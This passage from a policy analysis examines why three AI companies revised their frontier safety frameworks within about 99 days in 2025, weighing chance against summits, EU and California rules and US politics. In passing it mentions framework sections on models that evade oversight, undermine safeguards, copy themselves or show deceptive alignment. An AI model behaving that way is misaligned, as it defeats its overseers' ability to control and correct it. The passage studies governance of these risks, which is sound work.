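If Google DeepMind has revisions on both sides of OpenAI's, Anthropic can publish at any time in the 198 days, and the chance that it does is 1 − e^(−2 × 0.675), or 0.741. If Google DeepMind has them on one side only, Anthropic has 198 days minus the gap between the other two companies' revisions. For example, if Google DeepMind publishes 70 days before OpenAI, Anthropic can publish up to 99 days before OpenAI but no more than 29 days after it, because a later revision would be over 99 days from Google DeepMind's.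 The 0.636 is the average over all the gaps that the model allows.

The total is about 31%, up from 1% mostly because of two changes. Taking OpenAI's revision as given removes the factor of 8.7%, which leaves a 13% chance that both other companies publish in a particular window around it. This is reasonable because the question is why the revisions came together, not why OpenAI made one. Counting any window of the same length that contains all three revisions then raises the chance from 13% to 31%.

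The figure is about the same if only the date of OpenAI's revision is treated as random. In this version, all of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's revisions stay on their actual dates, and OpenAI's is equally likely to fall on any day since December 2023. It would complete a 99-day cluster if it fell between 22 December 2024 and 14 May 2025, or between 8 January and 25 July 2026. Those periods cover 341 of the 1,083 days, or about 31%.

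### Major revisions only

If only rewrites count, Anthropic drops out of the 2025 cluster, which shrinks to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 70 days apart.

Two companies coming that close is not surprising. Google DeepMind would have to publish a major revision within 70 days of OpenAI's on either side, a period of 140 days. If FSF 3.1 counts as minor, Google DeepMind has two major revisions and the chance is

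1 − e^(−140 × 2 ÷ 932) ≈ 26%

If FSF 3.1 counts as major, the chance is 36%. Even these figures understate the chance of such a pair, because three companies form three possible pairs, and any of them could have been noticed. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and FSF 3.1 were 52 days apart.

The minor revisions also affect the length of the window. All three companies had published a revision by 15 April, within 70 days of FSF 2.0, and the window runs to 99 days only because of RSP 2.2. Without that amendment, the cluster would be tighter, which would lower the probability of it arising by chance to about 19%. Counting minor revisions makes the cluster more striking by bringing in a third company, but it also gives Anthropic a high rate of revision, which makes a chance overlap with the other two more likely.

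How unusual the 2025 clustering looks also depends on what counts as a revision. The list excludes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework because it was a new document. If it were included, all three companies would have published something between 17 April and 28 May 2026, a span of 41 days. The new laws may have caused that cluster, so it does not prove that such clusters arise by chance, but it makes the 2025 window look less exceptional.

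### How far the figures can be trusted

The rates come from only twelve events, and OpenAI's comes from just one. They also come from the same dates that the model is supposed to test. Estimating them from the other months would avoid this overlap, but OpenAI made no revisions outside the window, so its rate would be zero and a cluster of all three companies would be impossible under the model.

The assumption of a constant rate is wrong for Anthropic, which published five of its eight revisions in the 134 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026. Its average over the whole period overstates how often it was making revisions in early 2025. Using only its record up to the end of 2025 (three revisions in 834 days) lowers the chance of a 99-day cluster to about 20%. Google DeepMind's gaps of 263, 230 and 207 days look more like a regular cycle than the random timing the model assumes, though three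 gaps are too few to be sure.

The list may also be missing recent revisions. The latest version on Google DeepMind's public list was 3.1 as of 29 July 2026, and a later revision would raise the company's rate of revision.

| Assumptions | Chance of a cluster of all three |
|---|---|
| 99 days, average rates for the whole period | 31% |
| The same, with one more revision by Google DeepMind | 38% |
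| 99 days, Anthropic's rate up to the end of 2025 | 20% |
| 70 days, average rates for the whole period | 19% |
| 70 days, Anthropic's rate up to the end of 2025 | 12% |

The lowest figure, 12%, deserves to be taken seriously because it uses the shortest span that includes all three companies' revisions and a revision rate closer to Anthropic's at the time. But that is still about a one in eight chance, which is too high to rule out coincidence.

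The 31% figure is the chance of seeing a cluster if the companies acted independently, not the chance that they did, so it doesn't show that the cluster was a coincidence. Judging that requires comparing coincidence with other explanations. A common cause could at best have made the cluster certain, so the cluster is at most about three times (1 ÷ 0.31) as likely under a common cause as under coincidence. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would end up at most about 76% confident in a common cause. With the 12% figure, these limits rise to about eight times and 89%.

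These are upper limits on how much the dates can support a shared cause. A cause that would have led the three companies to revise their frameworks this close together only half the time gets half as much support, and one that applied to a single company gets almost none. The calculation also can't show whether the Paris summit, the change of US government or competition is the more likely cause, because it uses only the time between the revisions.

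## Deadlines: the Paris summit, company timetables and later laws

The Paris summit probably led Google DeepMind to publish FSF 2.0 in the first week of February 2025 instead of a few weeks earlier or later. It is a poor explanation for the other three revisions in the 2025 window. Deadlines became more important later, when the European Union and California wrote safety frameworks into their rules, but those deadlines affected the wording of the companies' frameworks more clearly than the dates of their revisions.

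### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Paris deadline came from the Seoul commitments. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. By March 2025, METR had counted four more. The British government had added these companies to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

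Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the time of the French summit. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Its main requirements are:

- **Thresholds.** The company sets the points at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
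- **Safeguards.** It explains how it will find and apply measures that keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
- **Stopping.** In the extreme case, it does not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds.
- **Openness.** It explains what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in checking its work. If it later changes its approach, it publishes the reasons.

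The companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The UK government (2024) announced at the end of the summit that 27 countries would work on shared thresholds, but the companies' deadline did not depend on that work.

In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not fully keep the promise to give reasons for changes to their frameworks. Google DeepMind ended its testing schedule without explaining why, and OpenAI's change log was incomplete. The commitments contained no penalty for this.

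The duty to publish, however, required nothing new of the three companies. The UK government applied it only to companies that had "not done so already". Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. In that announcement, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, cited the Preparedness Framework as an example of the practices that the commitments would spread. All three companies could have met this commitment at the Paris summit with their existing frameworks, as OpenAI did.

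### The companies that had no framework

The deadline had more effect on companies that did not yet have a framework. METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024, and added nine more when it repeated the comparison in March 2025. Some of these seem to have appeared close to the deadline or after it. Cohere's file is dated February 2025, and METR used a draft of xAI's framework dated 20 February, after the summit.

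METR looked for nine common elements, three of which correspond closely to what the companies had promised in Seoul. Only three of the nine newcomers had all three:

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
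| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No |

Cohere, for example, wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. The deadline therefore got companies to publish documents more reliably than it got them to include the promised content. Stelling and colleagues found a similar weakness across the field. They calculated that a company adopting all its peers' best practices would score 54% on their criteria, three times the median, which puts the median at about 18%.

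Other signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six signatories that still had no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral is based in France, which hosted the summit. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, had said in May 2024 that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris.

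So a company could ignore the summit with few consequences, but many chose to publish for it. That makes it plausible that a company with an existing framework would also want something new to show there.

### Google DeepMind and the summit

Google DeepMind published FSF 2.0 six days before the summit. In the announcement, it called the Seoul commitments "an important step" and said it hoped the new version would build on them. It attributed the revision to work with outside experts and its experience applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, not to the commitments.

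Google DeepMind had also published its first framework just before a summit. Two summits in the series, Seoul and Paris, took place in the twelve months from May 2024, and the company published each of its first two versions in the week before one of them. A date picked at random from that year would have had about a 4% chance (14 days out of 365) of falling in either week. Two cases are not many, and the pattern is easy to pick out in hindsight. But it is better evidence of a deadline than the closeness of the three companies' dates, because the companies did not choose when the summits took place.

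Google DeepMind also had its own deadline. Dragan and colleagues had set a target of early 2025 for implementing the first framework in full. The company could hardly do that until it had decided which safeguards each threshold called for, and version 2.0 settled this for security, more or less on time. The British government was also describing the French summit as an event of "early 2025", so the two deadlines fell within the same few weeks, and the dates alone don't show which one prompted the revision. The internal target better explains why the revision came around the turn of the year, while the summit better explains the particular week.

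FSF 2.0 only partly supports the idea that Google DeepMind was revising its framework to meet the Seoul commitments. The new security levels and wider use of safety cases brought the framework closer to the promise to explain how safeguards would keep risks below the thresholds. But the signatories had also promised to stop if safeguards were not enough, and Google DeepMind moved away from that promise by softening its wording on pauses. If its main aim had been to satisfy the commitments, it probably would not have made that change a week before the summit.

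The summit also does little to explain why the revisions came so close together. If OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their dates, Google DeepMind could have published on any day from 6 January to 23 July 2025 and all three companies would still have issued revisions within 99 days of each other. The summit would have created the cluster only if it had delayed FSF 2.0 by about a month. That could have happened if Google DeepMind had held back a finished text over the winter, but there is no sign that it did.

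### OpenAI and Anthropic after the summit

OpenAI published its second version on 15 April, nine weeks after the summit ended. It had already met the summit's deadline with its 2023 beta, which METR was still analysing in March. OpenAI also had no timetable of its own for an April revision, since it first promised a yearly review in the new version. It gave four reasons for the revision, and none of them was a deadline.

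Anthropic had finished its major rewrite well before the Paris summit. RSP 2.1 came seven weeks after the summit and RSP 2.2 thirteen weeks after. Version 2.1 fulfilled an earlier promise to add thresholds. Anthropic had set no date for adding them, so the promise explains the revision's content but only loosely its timing.

### The EU Code of Practice in draft

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, set another deadline. Its obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including extra ones for the most advanced models, were due to apply from 2 August 2025. Independent experts published drafts of a Code of Practice in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Companies would be able to sign the final code as one way to show that they complied with the act.

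The third draft contained 16 safety and security commitments for providers of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The first was to adopt and implement a "Safety and Security Framework" detailing how the company would assess risks, reduce them and govern the process (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Another was to compare each model's risks with acceptance criteria that the company had fixed in advance. The drafters held workshops for model providers, so the companies could learn what was coming.

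The timetable for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice overlapped closely with the 2025 window. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the drafters had originally planned the third draft for the week of 17 February. They published it on 11 March. The AI Act called for a final version by 2 May. OpenAI's revision came 17 days before that date and Anthropic's RSP 2.2 came 12 days after it. Anthropic published RSP 2.1 even closer to a deadline, on 31 March, the day after comments on the third draft closed.

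These matches are probably coincidental. The 30 March deadline was for sending comments to the drafters, and the 2 May deadline was for the drafters themselves, so neither required a company to publish anything. The final Code did not appear until 10 July.

The content of the revisions also matches the Code poorly. The drafts called for more detail, including risk assessment at appropriate points throughout a model's life. The final version, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to describe and justify the points that trigger lighter tests, and gives elapsed time and training compute as examples. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both just dropped such triggers, which a company preparing for the Code would more likely have kept.

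Some of the additions, such as Google DeepMind's safety cases and OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, resemble parts of the drafts. But Anthropic had introduced a similar report in October 2024, a month before the first draft of the Code. The drafters also drew on industry practice, which may explain some of the resemblance.

### When frameworks became a legal matter

Some supporters of the Seoul commitments had expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, said in the UK government announcement that other regulatory measures would have to accompany the commitments. He later chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code.

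Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the finished Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The obligations behind it took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce them only from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The Office can request information and recall models, among other powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

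California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. It states that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them report enough to protect the public. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. It also bars the developer from making false or misleading statements about its compliance with that framework. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

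| | Seoul commitments | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Optional way to comply with the AI Act | Law, with civil penalties |
| When the framework is due | Before the Paris summit | At least two weeks before a model goes on the EU market | From 1 January 2026 |
| Review | Continuous, with no set interval | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| After a change | Publish the reasons, with no time limit | Keep a change log of how and why | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if the change is material |

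The last row matters most for silent changes. If SB 53 had applied in February 2025, Google DeepMind would have had to justify dropping its testing schedule, provided this counted as a material modification. The section does not define "material", so a company has some room to decide that a change is too small to need justification.

### Google DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google DeepMind published FSF 3.0 on 22 September 2025, 74 days after the final EU Code and a week before California's governor signed SB 53. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It widened the CBRN threshold from low-resourced actors to "low to medium resourced" ones, and required a safety case before large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up or automate AI research. Other changes loosened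 the rules. The text no longer mentions putting development on hold, although adequate security is one of its tests for continuing, and the section on misaligned models is now "illustrative only".

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attributed the revision to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practices. They did not mention any law. The wording of Google DeepMind's new text nevertheless follows the EU Code closely in places, and version 3.1 of April 2026 contains several phrases that match SB 53:

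| Legal text | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|
| EU Code: reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner on reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy has been "materially undermined" | FSF 3.0: update it every year, or sooner on the same grounds, in nearly the same words |
| EU Code: identify and analyse systemic risks, then determine whether they are acceptable | FSF 3.0: the same three steps, and a new summary of "risk acceptance criteria" |
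| SB 53: secure weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" | FSF 3.1: adds unauthorised modification to a passage that had covered only theft |
| SB 53: internal governance practices "to ensure implementation" | FSF 3.1: new section on a governance structure meant to ensure implementation |
| SB 53: review the framework yearly and update it "as appropriate" | FSF 3.1: promises a yearly review, where 3.0 had promised a yearly update |

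The first row is the most telling, because two groups are unlikely to word the same test identically by chance. The law firm Kennedys describes the test in its summary of the Code. In FSF 2.0, Google DeepMind had promised only to review the framework "periodically". The last row shows that a law can also weaken a promise, since a company can review a document without changing it.

The Code requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and FSF 3.0 contains no such estimate, though Google may give the AI Office information that it does not publish.

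In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security for the misuse thresholds to a new "Level 2+", with protection against insiders and non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises this change but calls the new governance section thin, because it does not identify who makes which decisions or who can block a release. One would expect such a thin section if the company had added it mainly to cover a subject on California's list. Version 3.1 also has the framework's first change log with any detail, but the log does not give reasons for the changes. In a short note added to its September 2025 post, the company explains only the new lower tier of thresholds, which it introduced to spot less extreme risks sooner.

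These two revisions, which don't mention the law, show that Google DeepMind can follow an outside rule closely without giving it as a reason. That the company didn't cite the Paris summit as a reason for FSF 2.0 in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that the summit played no part.

### Separate documents for regulators

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a new document in response to the new rules and kept their older frameworks alongside it. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, and it covers both SB 53 and the EU Code. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework must have appeared by 17 April 2026, because FSF 3.1 cites Anthropic's page about it.

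OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but its new document brought back a closely related subject. OpenAI writes that the document covers "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The new legal requirements are the most likely reason for this addition, because OpenAI had not changed the criteria it used to exclude persuasion. Those requirements may also have contributed to Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, although Google DeepMind credits its own research.

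*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that separate compliance documents were unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision not to write one. Having two documents does let a company rewrite its voluntary framework as often as it likes without changing the legal text. It is unclear how far this works in California, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which is broad enough to describe the RSP and the Preparedness Framework too.

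### Legal dates and the revisions of 2026

The three companies made six revisions in 2026, none close to a legal date. SB 53 took effect on 1 January, and the first revision of the year, RSP 3.0, followed 54 days later. RSP 3.4 came 25 days before the EU's enforcement powers over new models were due to begin on 2 August, but it was a small update. FSF 3.1 appeared more than three months from either date, and five months before Google DeepMind's yearly update was due.

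The Paris summit explains the timing of FSF 2.0 better than any legal date explains the timing of a 2026 revision. The laws are more useful for explaining content, because Google DeepMind's text uses phrases from them, whereas FSF 2.0 follows some parts of the Seoul commitments and departs from others.

This difference makes sense because a summit gathers governments and reporters for two days, and a company that publishes a month later misses that audience. A law gives no such reward for publishing on a particular day. Apart from SB 53's effective date, most of the new deadlines also depend on when the company acts. The EU Code counts back from a model's release, and SB 53 allows 30 days after a material change. These deadlines limit how late a company can publish, but the company still decides when to release a model or change its rules.

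Yearly reviews do not require a new version of a framework. OpenAI promised to review its framework every year, and the first review was due in April 2026, but OpenAI had not published a new version by 5 December.

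## The change in US policy

The new US administration set no deadline for companies to publish or change a safety framework. If it influenced the four revisions made between February and May 2025, it did so by changing what the companies hoped for or feared. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework is the change it is most likely to have influenced. Most of the other changes either began before the 2024 election or made the rules stricter in ways the administration had not asked for. Anthropic cited politics when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but that argument does not fit the 2025 revisions well.

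### From the revoked order to the proposed moratorium

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's main order on AI. Biden's order had made developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It had not required them to have a safety framework, so revoking it did not remove any duty to keep one. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order among 78 measures revoked together and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump's general complaints in it were about diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy.

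Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that some existing policies were barriers to innovation and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan, and had to identify anything done under Biden's order that hindered the new policy. On 6 February the White House science office asked the public for suggestions, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the government's archive of the replies. The deadline was 15 March.

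Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's thinking more fully at the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". When a dominant company asks for safety regulation, he argued, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. But he also promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from gaining AI capabilities that threaten everyone. His main target was binding regulation, particularly in Europe.

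The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* describes as a pledge to develop AI in an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" way. The British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. A British source denied that the country was trying to please Washington, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The Law Gazette reported that the US declined to give its reasons. *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. None of these objections concerned company safety frameworks.

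CSIS also notes that many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had kept them, but that none presented its framework at the summit. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products. This somewhat weakens the case that Google DeepMind wanted a new framework to show in Paris, although a company can meet a deadline without presenting its framework there.

Two further steps came at the end of the February to May 2025 period or after it. On 11 May, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 3 June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025),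 Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The renamed body still had the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities, with developers' consent, and was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

The moratorium proposal came only three days before RSP 2.2, and the renaming came after all four revisions. Neither is a plausible cause of the revisions, though rumours that the institute would lose the word "safety" from its name were already circulating in Paris in February.

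### Three routes from Washington to a framework

A change of government could have affected a voluntary document in at least three ways:

- **Less fear of regulation.** A company may keep strict voluntary rules partly to persuade legislators that they need not write binding ones. If no law is coming, that benefit shrinks, and the costliest promises become harder to defend inside the company.
- **A wish to please the government.** A company that wants contracts, quick permits or favourable export rules may drop language that officials dislike.
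- **Safety work recast as national security.** A company may go on with much the same work but present it as protection against hostile states and terrorists, which the administration also wanted.

These predict different things:

| Route | Likely timing | Likely wording |
|---|---|---|
| Less fear of regulation | Any time after the November 2024 election, with no reason to hurry | Weaker promises on pausing, testing and outside checks, and few additions |
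| Wish to please | Near events that officials would notice, such as the inauguration or the deadline for Action Plan comments | Less about "safety", misinformation and bias |
| National security | Around the Action Plan submissions of March 2025 | More about weapons, hostile states and the theft of models |

The dates show little about whether the change in policy influenced the revisions. Google DeepMind published FSF 2.0 only 15 days after the inauguration, but the companies had known since 5 November who would be president, and Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so Google DeepMind had three months to take the election into account. It published a week before Vance's speech and two days before the request for comments, so it could not have been responding to either. RSP 2.1 came 16 days after the comment deadline, and OpenAI's framework came a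 month after it. A company hoping to impress the officials writing the plan would more likely have published before the deadline and cited the new document in its comments.

### Loosening before the election

Anthropic had already softened its commitments in RSP 2.0, three weeks before the 2024 presidential election. It doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped a rule that tests had to leave a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute and, without comment, rewrote its commitment on pausing. So although the softer wording on pauses, tests and audits in early 2025 is consistent with companies no longer fearing regulation, it may have had other causes.

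The change log reprinted in Anthropic's current policy gives practical reasons for the testing changes. The three-month schedule had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Google DeepMind could easily have run into the same problem, since the testing schedule it abandoned in February 2025 used the same sixfold and three-month figures. A developer could have found such a schedule inconvenient whichever party held the presidency.

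It is also unclear whether the companies had less regulation to fear. Federal regulation had become less likely, but the EU was drafting its Code of Practice, and OpenAI counted 781 AI bills proposed in US states by early March. A company facing those bills has a reason to keep its voluntary rules credible, because it can cite them to argue that a law is unnecessary. The prospect of lighter regulation can therefore lead a company to weaken or strengthen its framework, and it does not adequately explain which promises a company would drop.

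### The submissions of March 2025

All three companies answered the White House's request for ideas within weeks of revising their frameworks, and their replies show how each presented itself to the new government. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that they did not all want the same things.

OpenAI's reply was the friendliest. Lehane (2025), its vice-president of global affairs, quoted Trump and Vance in his opening and wrote of protecting people's freedom to use AI from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". He proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government. Companies that joined would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. In return, the government would protect them from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example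 of such a rule was California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. The federal government would also give companies classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

Like Lehane's document, the Preparedness Framework of the following month lets the company decide how far outsiders may check its work. Both also rely on the observation that developers can improve models ever more quickly, which Lehane used as a reason for optimism about the economy and the framework uses as a reason for more automated testing. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear weapons, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified, is also easier to understand given Lehane's request for classified information.

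Lehane's proposal on regulation covers threats from hostile states and from people misusing models. Unlike OpenAI's framework, it does not mention models that evade oversight, undermine safeguards or copy themselves. OpenAI evidently thought the government would be less interested in these subjects, but it kept them in the framework and gave misaligned models more space than before.

Anthropic was more willing to ask for things the administration might not like. In its submission of 6 March, Anthropic (2025) urged the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the institute's testing agreements with companies. It argued that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for those risks. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of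 biological weapons development. It also asked for tighter limits on chip exports and much better security at AI laboratories. A month earlier, Vance had told his audience to distrust large companies that asked for safety rules, as Anthropic was now doing.

Anthropic did adapt its language, writing of American "dominance" and presenting nearly all its safety proposals as national security measures. RSP 2.1, published 25 days later, partly fits this emphasis because it added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes. But Anthropic had promised new thresholds the previous October, and one for state programmes was an obvious next step after one for amateurs.

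RSP 2.2 instead loosened a security requirement. In March, Anthropic had warned the White House that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously damage the whole system of export controls. In May, it revised its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. A company revising its rules to look tough on foreign espionage would not have made this change. Anthropic explained that the dangers at that level depend much more on many people getting past a model's safeguards than on a few employees stealing it, which may well be right.

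Google wrote less about safety in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The company welcomed the goal of American AI dominance and called for policies to support it. Its summary starts with investment, particularly in the energy supply that AI needs. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Its framework, by contrast, had gained a section on deceptive alignment, which Google also described in a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Google thus adjusted its emphasis to its audience but kept deceptive alignment, the less welcome subject, in its framework.

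The three companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that made its own submission. *FMF Response* (2025) describes the group's purpose as managing the most significant risks to national security and public safety. That also describes much of what the companies' frameworks had always covered. OpenAI's, for example, had tracked cyberattacks and CBRN weapons since 2023. The companies could therefore talk to the administration about security by choosing which parts of their existing rules to mention, without rewriting them.

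The changes to the frameworks do not show a consistent turn towards national security either, since the three companies moved in different directions on weapons. OpenAI's shortened list of tracked risks matches the renamed US institute's "demonstrable risks" quite closely, but OpenAI published seven weeks before the Commerce Department did.

### Persuasion and "so-called misinformation"

A wish to please the government best explains why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The old category partly covered influence on elections, and officials in the new administration regarded much work on misinformation as censorship. In Paris, Vance mocked European rules on "so-called misinformation" and promised that American AI would never restrict free speech. A company that measured how well its models could change political opinions, and restricted them accordingly, might have seemed to be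 doing what he condemned.

OpenAI's vague explanation for the removal leaves room for this suspicion. But OpenAI also kept its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. These policies are closer to what Vance was attacking than the threshold OpenAI removed, which covered future models that could talk almost anyone into anything. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to avoid a charge of censorship, it would have had more reason to drop these policies than the threshold.

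Later events also count against the political explanation, though not decisively. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, under the same administration, and apparently did not expect this to hurt it much in Washington. OpenAI returned to the subject in a separate document once European and Californian rules made it relevant. Politics may have made it easier for OpenAI to drop persuasion in April 2025, particularly as the company was already moving to a narrower list of severe and measurable harms.

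The companies' other choices are harder to explain as an attempt to please the US administration, because an official who shared Vance's view of hand-wringing about safety would have seen them as more hand-wringing. Google DeepMind kept the word "safety" in its framework's title, required more safety cases and wrote its first rules on deceptive alignment. OpenAI introduced Safeguards Reports.

### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's missing commitments

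Two other changes from the same weeks look more political than anything in the frameworks. Google made the first on 4 February, the day it published FSF 2.0. It removed the list of applications it would not pursue from its AI Principles, which date from 2018. The list had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

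This shows that Google's leaders were thinking about geopolitics on the day the new framework appeared. The change to the principles also allowed Google to take on military work that the new administration was likely to want. But the AI Principles govern what Google chooses to build and sell, while the framework deals mostly with what others might do with its models, or what the models might do by themselves. Google could drop the weapons pledge without changing the framework, and nothing in FSF 2.0 makes military sales easier. Google published the new principles with its annual report on responsible AI, so the framework may have come out the same day because the company was releasing several related documents at once.

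Anthropic's change was smaller. By early March, it had removed from its website a list of voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023. The commitments included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the removal, and TechCrunch reported it on 5 March. Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to the site showing how it was meeting them.

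Anthropic had given no notice of the change, but it was probably not trying to hide its links to the Biden administration. In a submission to the White House on 6 March, the day after TechCrunch's report, it recommended that the Trump administration use Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI to buy and test advanced systems. Anthropic endorsed the memorandum while it was at risk of being cancelled. Trump had ordered a review of all of Biden's security memoranda on his first day in office, and the recommendations on which to cancel were due the same day as Anthropic's submission.

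Changes in which politics may have played a part tend to look like these two episodes. Google and Anthropic each deleted a short passage associated with views that had gone out of favour, and neither replaced it with a stricter rule. The framework revisions were longer, more technical and much more mixed.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

None of the three companies gave a political reason for its revisions between February and May 2025. Anthropic did give one for RSP 3.0, which it published on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic named "an anti-regulatory political climate" as one of three problems that together made the old policy unworkable at higher capability levels.

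In 2023, Anthropic knew that some later safeguards, such as protecting models against the most capable states, would probably be beyond any single company. It hoped that by the time models became dangerous enough to need them, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic planned to apply the safeguards itself, then use its test results as evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

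According to Anthropic, three things went wrong:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available.
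- **Governments did not step in.** Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level.
- **The highest safeguards were out of reach.** RAND describes its fifth security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

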